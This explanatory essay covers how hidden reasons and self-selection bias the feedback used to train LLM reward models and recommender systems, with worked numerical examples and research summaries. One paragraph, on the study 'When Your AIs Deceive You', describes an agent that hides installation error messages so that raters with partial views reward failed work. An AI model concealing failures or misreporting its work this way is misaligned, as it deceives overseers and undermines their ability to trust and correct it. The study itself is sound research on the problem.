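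The paper reports performance gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a language model behaves. However, its reward models were trained on public collections of ratings, such as HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, not on logs from a working assistant.

The weights can't correct for a reason for leaving feedback if the data don't record it. Suppose 200 people ask for the same piece of code and get the same response. It works for 120 of them and fails for the other 80, who have an older version of some library. Of the 120, 5% leave a rating, all positive, while 30% of the 80 leave one, all negative. The log then contains 6 positive and 24 negative ratings, an approval rate of 20%, when the true rate is 60%.

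The response is identical for everyone, so a propensity to rate calculated from the prompt and response is too: 30/200, or 15%. Weighting by its inverse turns the 6 positive and 24 negative ratings into 40 and 160, and the approval rate stays at 20%. To get the right answer, an analyst would have to know whether each user's code ran. The 6 positive ratings would then count as 6 / 0.05 = 120 and the 24 negative ones as 24 / 0.30 = 80. The analyst would also need this information for the users who didn't rate, because the 5% and 30% can't be estimated without it.

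A companion method, ImplicitRM, deals with feedback that is only ever positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of copying. A user who copies a response presumably likes it, but one who doesn't may dislike it or may simply have no use for a copy. People often copy factual answers and rarely copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it. The method assumes that

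P(copy) = P(user likes the response) × P(user would act on liking it)

and estimates both factors from the prompt and the response. It uses them to guess how likely each uncopied response is to have pleased its reader, then trains the reward model on those guesses.

However, the log records only the product of two rates, how often users like a response and how often they copy one they like. If users copy 20% of some kind of response, they may like 80% and copy a quarter of those, or like 40% and copy half of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates for the uncopied responses are already right. In tests on three public datasets, the method did considerably better than treating every uncopied response as disliked. It explained 31% of the variation in true preferences instead of 12% on HelpSteer, and 79% instead of 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Since copying alone can't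 separate the two rates, some of this success must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the underlying network, which other researchers had already trained as a reward model.

The tests were also easier than real use because they contained no disagreement about the same text. The researchers simulated the copying and made its probability depend on whether the response was good. But each response in these datasets has one fixed rating, so anything that depends on the rating also depends on the text. Real users disagree about the same text for reasons such as which version of a library they use.

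### When raters differ in ways nobody recorded

Random comparisons and complete feedback would remove the biases described so far, but hidden information would still affect what a reward model learns. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It includes differences in what raters know and in the standards they apply. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

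Suppose raters try out three pieces of code. A is elegant but fails with the old version of a library. B is clumsier but works with both the old and new versions, and C works with both but runs slowly. The 60% of raters who have the new version rank them A, B, C, and the 40% who have the old version rank them B, C, A. The data don't record which version each rater had.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
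|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If every pair comes up equally often, the reward model ranks B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. This may be a sensible compromise, since B works for everyone. But B ranks highest only because the developers included C, which no one likes best. Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The labels also don't record how much is at stake. If A deleted the files of everyone with the old version, it would still beat B in 60% of comparisons.

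Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign that raters were judging by something outside the data, and a developer can then choose responses that do reasonably well even at the bottom of their range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where the two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, are a hidden context if the model isn't told which one applies. They found that it made the system less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training. The width of the range indicates that something is missing but doesn't identify it, which is also true of the adjustments that Benac and colleagues fitted to doctors' decisions.

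A rater's own condition might be one of the missing things. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long hours of distressing work could change which responses people prefer. If *s* stands for the rater's state, the share of labels favouring response *y* over *y′* is an average over states:

P(y preferred to y′) = E over s of { 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′, s) − r(y, s))) }

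If raters' states vary at random around a stable preference, they add noise that averaging over many labels reduces. Averaging doesn't help if most raters are under strain for months. Suppose rested raters pick the more soothing of two responses 45% of the time, exhausted raters pick it 65% of the time, and exhausted raters supply 60% of the labels. The soothing response then wins 57% of comparisons, and a reward model will score it higher however many labels there are.

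*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this part of the argument by analyzing a better-documented bias, the tendency to prefer responses that agree with the user. The analysis assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any function, and even then a systematic bias in the labels passes into the reward.

Checking whether raters agree with one another may not catch a condition they share, since three exhausted people may agree because they are exhausted. Agreement does help filter out individual quirks. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, a trained reward model matched single raters' labels only about 60% of the time, hardly better than an untrained one. On pairs where three raters agreed, it matched their label 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the untrained model.

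Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content rather than people who rank responses. They call the effect a rater state confound, but when a program assigns the responses at random, fatigue biases the labels without being a confounder in the sense used for doctors. It would become one if it were also linked to what people rate, for instance if an employer gave all the disturbing prompts to the same team. Dataset builders could test for this by recording when each rater worked and what they had seen beforehand, details that public datasets usually omit.

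Raters can also know less than the system they are judging. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI agent did. For example, an agent installing software might hide the error messages, so that the log the rater reads shows no sign that the installation failed. Training on the rater's judgements can then reward the agent for making its work look better than it was, or for putting effort into reassuring the rater. This is the reverse of the hospital case, where the doctors knew more than the learner, and propensity weights wouldn't correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what the raters could see can sometimes infer the true reward, but that in other cases several rewards fit the same feedback.

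### Asking for the reason

The simplest way to learn why someone preferred a response is to ask, but chatbot users often explain unprompted. When code fails on a user's machine, the user tends to say so in the next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such remarks help language models improve responses. They took good responses to 500 difficult prompts and had a model introduce four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, which gave 2,000 flawed responses. Two models, the larger of which had also introduced the errors, then tried to improve each response with and without feedback about the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

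When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger model also judged which revision was better. The last column shows how often it picked the one with feedback.

| Responses | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
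| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

A developer who replaced users' labels with a model's judgements would therefore lose some of what the users know. The loss was greatest for problems that the larger model couldn't fix by itself, where feedback matters most.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and human checks agreed closely with its decisions for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but weakly for real complaints (0.24). The 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because the judge could declare a tie. The feedback on planted errors came from the model that had planted them, so it was better informed than most users' feedback.

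Some complaints reflect the user's own preferences more than the quality of the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Without that explanation, a reward model would have only an unhappy reaction to a good recipe to learn from. The researchers used a model to remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, and 47.9% of the complaints remained. The removed complaints would mislead a reward model meant for all users, but they are good evidence of what the users who made them want.

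*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses stated reasons directly in training. Its method, ReCouPLe, collects a short explanation with each preference and turns it into a direction in the network's internal representation. The network learns to score the options mainly by features along that direction. If a rater prefers one robot's attempt "because it kept the cup upright", the colour of the table should no longer affect the score, even if most of the good attempts took place at a white table. The method improved results when such accidental patterns changed between training and testing. However, it scores the behaviour of agents rather than answers in a conversation, where reasons are often vaguer.

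Asking raters for their reasons helps only if they give the real ones. Raters may not know why a cheerful answer appealed to them, and a tired rater is unlikely to mention being tired. Stated reasons are most useful when people know what they are basing a choice on, such as a food allergy or an error message. In coding, software can often record this information directly. If the log included whether the program crashed, a reward model could be trained to compare apologies that followed a crash with other responses that followed a crash, and it would no longer penalize the apologies for the crash.

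## Recommender systems: logs, random exposure and what users say

Recommender systems learn mostly from clicks, views and ratings, which can give a wrong picture of what people want. Users pick items for reasons the platform can't see, such as a friend's praise for a film. The platform also chooses which items to show them, for reasons that a model trained on the clicks may not account for.

Suppose 200 of a film site's 1,000 users love opera, but the site's records don't show this. The site offers a comedy and a film about an opera house. Of the opera lovers, 180 watch the opera film, and 90% of those like it. Of the other 800 users, 40 watch it, and 20% of those like it. Both groups like the comedy 60% of the time.

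| Film | Liked by those who watched it | Liked if everyone watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Opera film | 170 of 220 (77%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |
| Comedy | 60% | 60% |

A site that ranked films by how much their viewers liked them would recommend the opera film to everyone, although most people would prefer the comedy. A love of opera is the confounder, as severity of illness is in the hospital, but it makes the film look better than it is.

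Click logs also often don't show whether a user ignored an item or never saw it (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). Items near the top of a page get more attention regardless of merit, and public opinion can sway ratings. Because clicks are later used as training data, small distortions can grow.

### When the platform knows its own reasons

A platform has an advantage over someone studying hospital records because it decided what to show and can log everything that went into those decisions. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, want to know how showing an item affects clicks. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* explains why this logging seems to rule out hidden confounding. A confounder would have to influence what the system shows, and the system can respond only to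 information it has.

This argument applies to the effect that showing an item has on clicks, but not to the effect that watching a film has on liking it, because the user decides what to watch and the platform can't log the user's reasons.

Even for clicks, the argument fails if a model ignores something that influenced the recommendations in its training data. Merkov and colleagues show how an engineering team could do this by accident:

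1. On day 0, the system recommends items at random.
2. On day 1, it uses a model trained on day 0's log that considers only one feature of each user, *x₁*.
3. On day 2, it uses a model that also considers a second feature, *x₂*, and clicks increase.
4. The team then decides that *x₂* isn't worth the engineering cost. On day 3, it goes back to a model that considers only *x₁*, trained on day 2's log.

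The training method that worked on day 1 now gives wrong answers. Suppose *x₂* records whether a user follows opera singers, and on day 2 the system used it to show the opera film to 180 opera lovers and 40 other people. A model trained without *x₂* estimates that 77% of viewers like the film and recommends it to everyone on day 3, when only 34% like it. Ignoring *x₂* was harmless on day 1 because *x₂* had not affected the recommendations.

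Merkov and colleagues simulated this with ten items, two features with five values each, and 400,000 samples. The click rate fell on day 3 and recovered on day 4, because day 3's log came from a system that ignored *x₂*.

Waiting a day doesn't help during an A/B test in which only one version uses *x₂* and both learn from a shared log. The version with *x₂* keeps adding recommendations that depend on *x₂*, and these bias what the simpler version learns for as long as the test runs. The team will probably overestimate the value of *x₂*, since the simpler version would do better on its own. Giving each version its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

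Dividing a system into modules can have the same effect. To maximise sales, a shop might multiply one model's estimate of the chance of a click by another's estimate of the chance that a click leads to a sale. The second model learns only from items that people clicked, a much smaller dataset, so its designers have good reason to give it fewer features. But then it ignores some of the features that determined which items people saw. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the relevant features, then looking for simpler rules that score well according to that model. They use simulations to show how the problem arises, but don't measure how much worse it makes real systems perform.

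Researchers who work with someone else's log often have no record of why the platform recommended each item. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, consider using an old log to estimate how well a new system would perform, which is usually done with propensity weighting. When the log doesn't include the propensities, analysts often use each item's overall share of recommendations instead, which ignores differences between users.

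In the film example, 22% of users saw the opera film, so each view would count 1/0.22 = 4.55 times. The 170 likes become 773 per 1,000 users, which is still 77%. Using the true propensities of 90% for opera lovers and 5% for everyone else would give the correct total of 162/0.9 + 8/0.05 = 340 likes.

Standard checks on the weights don't detect this. One check compares each item's propensity with how often the item appears in the log, and the two match because the analyst calculated the propensity from that frequency. Another tests whether the weights average 1 across all users, which they do here, since 220 × 4.55 / 1,000 ≈ 1. Jeunen and London prove that weights of this kind pass the second check whichever new system the analyst is evaluating.

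They also simulated two million recommendations of two items. One item pleased 70% of users, while the other pleased everyone in a minority and nobody else. The weighted estimate ranked the minority's item first unless the old system's recommendations had a good deal of randomness. If the minority is 40% of users, for instance, the ranking is wrong unless the old system gives at least 22% of users the item that suits them less.

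### Inferring hidden reasons from what people watched

A user's private reasons may affect many choices at once, and so leave a pattern in the data. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Inference for Recommender Systems*, try to use this pattern to correct for reasons that nobody recorded. Their method, the deconfounded recommender, works as follows:

1. Fit a model of which films each user watched, ignoring the ratings. The model describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers.
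2. Use it to calculate *â*, an estimate of how likely each user was to watch each film. This is the substitute confounder.
3. Fit a second model to the ratings, with *â* as an additional input.
4. Use the second model to predict how each user would rate the films they haven't seen, and recommend those with the highest predictions.

For a film the user has watched, the second model is

rating = θᵤ · βᵢ + γᵤâᵤᵢ + noise

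where θᵤ describes the tastes of user *u*, βᵢ describes film *i*, and γᵤ is how strongly the user's ratings vary with the chance of having watched the film.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an American who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because she has watched so many westerns, but the deconfounded recommender gives them more because she was unlikely to come across them and liked both.

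The idea comes from *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018). If a hidden factor influences many of a person's choices, those choices will be correlated. Wang and Blei argue that any model that fully accounts for the correlations must have captured the factor, even if nobody knows what it is.

Checking such a method requires ratings of items that users didn't choose. Two public datasets include them. Yahoo! R3 has over 300,000 ratings of songs that users picked, plus ratings by 5,400 users of ten randomly chosen songs each. In Coat, 290 users each rated 24 coats they picked and 16 chosen at random. Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings of items people had picked and tested on the ratings of random ones.

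They added the correction to three standard models and compared each with its uncorrected version on two measures of ranking quality. For users in the training data, the corrected version did better in all 12 comparisons. The gains were small, between 0.002 and 0.016 on the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. For new users, it did better in 8 of 12.

Other statisticians doubt the theory. In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019), Ogburn and colleagues argue that its main premise is incorrect, because a variable can account for all the correlations between choices and still miss a confounder. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives a simple case, adapted here to films. Half of all users are in a mood to watch exactly one of two films, and pick it at random. The other half watch both or neither, with equal probability. Overall, people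 who watch one film are no more or less likely to watch the other, so there is no correlation for the model to capture. But the mood is still a confounder if it also affects how people rate the films.

Imai and Jiang raise a different problem in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019). The method is supposed to compare people who have the same substitute confounder but watched different films. Because it calculates the substitute from what they watched, there may be no such people, which is a failure of overlap. They conclude that the method needs further restrictions on the model, which may severely limit its use.

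Wang and Blei defend the foundations of their work in a 2019 reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, but they acknowledge several limits. The method reduces bias but makes estimates less precise, and they don't recommend it when one choice leads to another. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects only one choice. That assumption is doubtful for films, because a friend's praise or a striking trailer often concerns just one film.

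The tests on randomly chosen items are useful because they don't depend on the disputed theory. They show that the correction usually helps a little on songs and coats, but they can't show that it has removed the confounding.

### Setting bounds, or showing items at random

Another approach is to assume a limit on how strong the hidden reasons could be, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Li (2026), in *PUID*, builds on an earlier method called the Robust Deconfounder. It assumes that hidden reasons change the odds of a user rating an item by at most a factor of Γ. If *p* is the propensity estimated from the recorded data, the correct weight then lies between

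1 + (1/*p* − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/*p* − 1)Γ

With a propensity of 20%, the usual weight is 5. If Γ is 2, the correct weight could be anything from 3 to 9. The program trains the recommender to do well even with the least favourable weights in this range.

The earlier method uses the same Γ for everyone, whereas Li estimates a separate one for each user-item pair. The scores below come from tests on items that users hadn't chosen themselves. They give the probability that a model ranks an item the user liked above one the user disliked, so guessing would score 0.5. KuaiRec is a dataset of short videos.

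| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.661 | 0.587 | 0.678 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 |
| Weighting with one bound for everyone | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| Weighting with separate bounds | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.766 |

Separate bounds improved on a single bound by less than 0.01 in each dataset. On KuaiRec, most of the improvement came from ordinary weighting. Li made the KuaiRec training data by deleting ratings from a set without self-selection, so this test provides little evidence of how strong confounding is on a real platform.

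The reasoning behind the separate bounds is also unclear. Li says hidden reasons should matter less when the recorded features predict well who rates what, but also assumes that hidden features are informative in proportion to the recorded ones. The formula for Γ follows the second assumption, so it gives wider bounds when the recorded features predict well. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right.

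A platform can avoid such assumptions by showing some items at random. In the film example, showing each film to 100 random users would give approval rates of about 34% and 60%, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct the ranking. It would also produce about 26 fewer likes than showing the comedy to all 200 people.

Learning each person's tastes this way would take far more data. KuaiRec has 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, or about 77 million possible pairs. Developers therefore use a small random sample to adjust what they learn from the much larger ordinary log, for example by choosing the weights that give the best predictions on the random sample. Li notes that models trained on such small samples can be unreliable. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, add that random recommendations inevitably make users less satisfied.

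Kang and colleagues also find, on three datasets, that models corrected for self-selection predict ratings of unselected items better than ordinary models do, but are worse at predicting ratings of the items users go on to choose. Ordinary models did well on items similar to those a user had already rated, and the corrections reduced this accuracy while improving predictions for other items. Kang and colleagues combine the two by relying on an ordinary model's predictions mainly for the more familiar items. A site that wants to predict next week's clicks needs accuracy on the items users will choose, while one that wants to suggest something new needs accuracy on unselected items.

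With random exposure, the platform no longer chooses which items each user sees, but users still decide whether to click, watch or leave a rating. Asking them to rate every randomly selected item, as Yahoo did with songs, reduces this self-selection. This is practical for songs but harder for two-hour films. Even perfectly random exposure shows only how people respond, which may differ from what they value.

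### Asking people what they expect to like

The opera lovers could have told the site about their taste. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how much such statements add to a recommender's data. The study used records from MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage asked members whether they had seen a film and, if they hadn't, how many stars they expected to give it.

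Members made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later, with a median gap of 58 days. Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. These recommenders also had all the ratings the member had made before the forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
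|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All the machine forecasts and other data combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column covers pairs of films that the same member later rated differently, so guessing would score 50%. It is based on only 77 members, and the gap in that column between the members and the trained recommenders could be due to chance. The members' lead is clearer in the other two columns.

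MovieLens's low correlation is partly due to which films the prompt showed. In 445 of the 551 cases, the film came from the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for that member. Its predictions for these films were very similar, which makes a high correlation hard to get. The trained recommenders still did much better on the same films.

Adding the member's forecast to the combined model reduced its squared error by 26%. The members therefore knew something that the data lacked, as did the emergency doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues. This knowledge seems to have been mostly about the particular film, because the members' earlier forecasts about other films gave no detectable improvement. A member might have disliked the trailer, or loved the director's earlier work without having rated it.

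Self-selection could also have affected this study, since members chose which films to watch and rate. They rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues scored every forecaster on the same films, but those films could still have favoured one forecaster, so they used propensity weighting based on how likely each forecast was to lead to a rating. With this weighting, the correlation for members' forecasts was 0.75 among films that already had at least 195 ratings, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 for the two standard recommenders.

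The weights can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded. If people who are unexpectedly bored by a film tend not to rate it, the members will seem better at forecasting than they are. The 551 cases are also only 2.1% of the forecasts, and they come from film enthusiasts who answered a prompt that went unanswered 98.8% of the time.

Members might also have given a film the rating they had forecast just to be consistent. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 cases where someone said they hadn't seen a film they had rated at least a month earlier. The forecast couldn't have influenced the old rating, but the correlation between them was still 0.67. The two standard recommenders did slightly better on these films, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73. Most of the films were older and popular, and the members had rated many others, so the recommenders had plenty of data. The members'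 advantage over the recommenders was largest for films with few ratings.

### Engagement and stated preferences

Predicted ratings fill gaps in the data, but they don't show whether a platform is optimizing for the right goal. Many platforms rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

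In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

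Only the order of the tweets was random, but every user judged both sets, so differences between users can't explain the results. Comparing the sets also helps separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom users choose to follow, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either set.

The algorithm selected more emotional tweets than the newest-first list did, and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Participants said its selection made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had already shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform than the newest-first list does.

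Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap by asking about broader values, such as tradition and caring for others. They studied 715 American users of X in 2024. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

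Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence is thin because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test.

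### Hidden information and impulse

Two people might each spend ten minutes reading the same furious argument online. One is a journalist writing about online abuse. The other meant to go to bed an hour ago and can't stop reading. A system that treats reading time as a sign of value will recommend more arguments to both, but the mistakes have different causes.

The journalist has a reason that the log doesn't contain. A system that knew about the article could predict that the journalist's interest would end when the article was finished. The other reader has no hidden purpose. Even with a complete record of their thoughts, a system trained to predict reading would still predict that they will read the next argument, and would still show it to them. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, presents the same difficulty.

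Better use of the records would correct only part of the error caused by angry replies. People often reply because they disagree, and the text usually makes this clear, so a system that used the text could distinguish a quarrel from a friendly chat. But some people can't resist quarrels they would rather avoid. To handle these cases, the designers would have to decide that such replies are poor evidence of what people value, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

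Asking people can help with both problems. The journalist can explain the article, and the tired reader can say they would rather see fewer arguments. But people's answers have their own biases. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, as Milli and colleagues note, because stated preferences may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Someone might reject a hostile tweet in a survey because rejecting it seems respectable.

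People can also be wrong about how much they will enjoy something. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to events. In one experiment, participants predicted their own enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from a description of it. The MovieLens forecasts were more accurate than this research would suggest. The average difference between forecast and rating was only 0.02 stars. But the most confident members were too optimistic. For the same forecast, their later ratings were 0.4 stars lower than those of the least confident members.

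Even honest ratings vary. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart, they gave the same number of stars only 49% of the time. Earlier studies found that ratings shift towards any predicted rating the site displays.

A forecast of a film rating can be compared with the rating the person gives after watching it, although that is also a self-report. The Twitter survey has no such check, so it is harder to tell whether its participants were reporting their values or giving respectable answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank content can make people more likely to keep using a platform. This is some evidence that people report their values in surveys, because the effect would be surprising if their answers were only respectable.

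Milli and colleagues also worked out what participants would have seen if their stated preferences had determined the ranking. Those posts contained less anger and less hostility towards the other political side, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's own views. If people prefer such content after thinking about it, the ranking reflects their values accurately, even if the result is bad for political debate.
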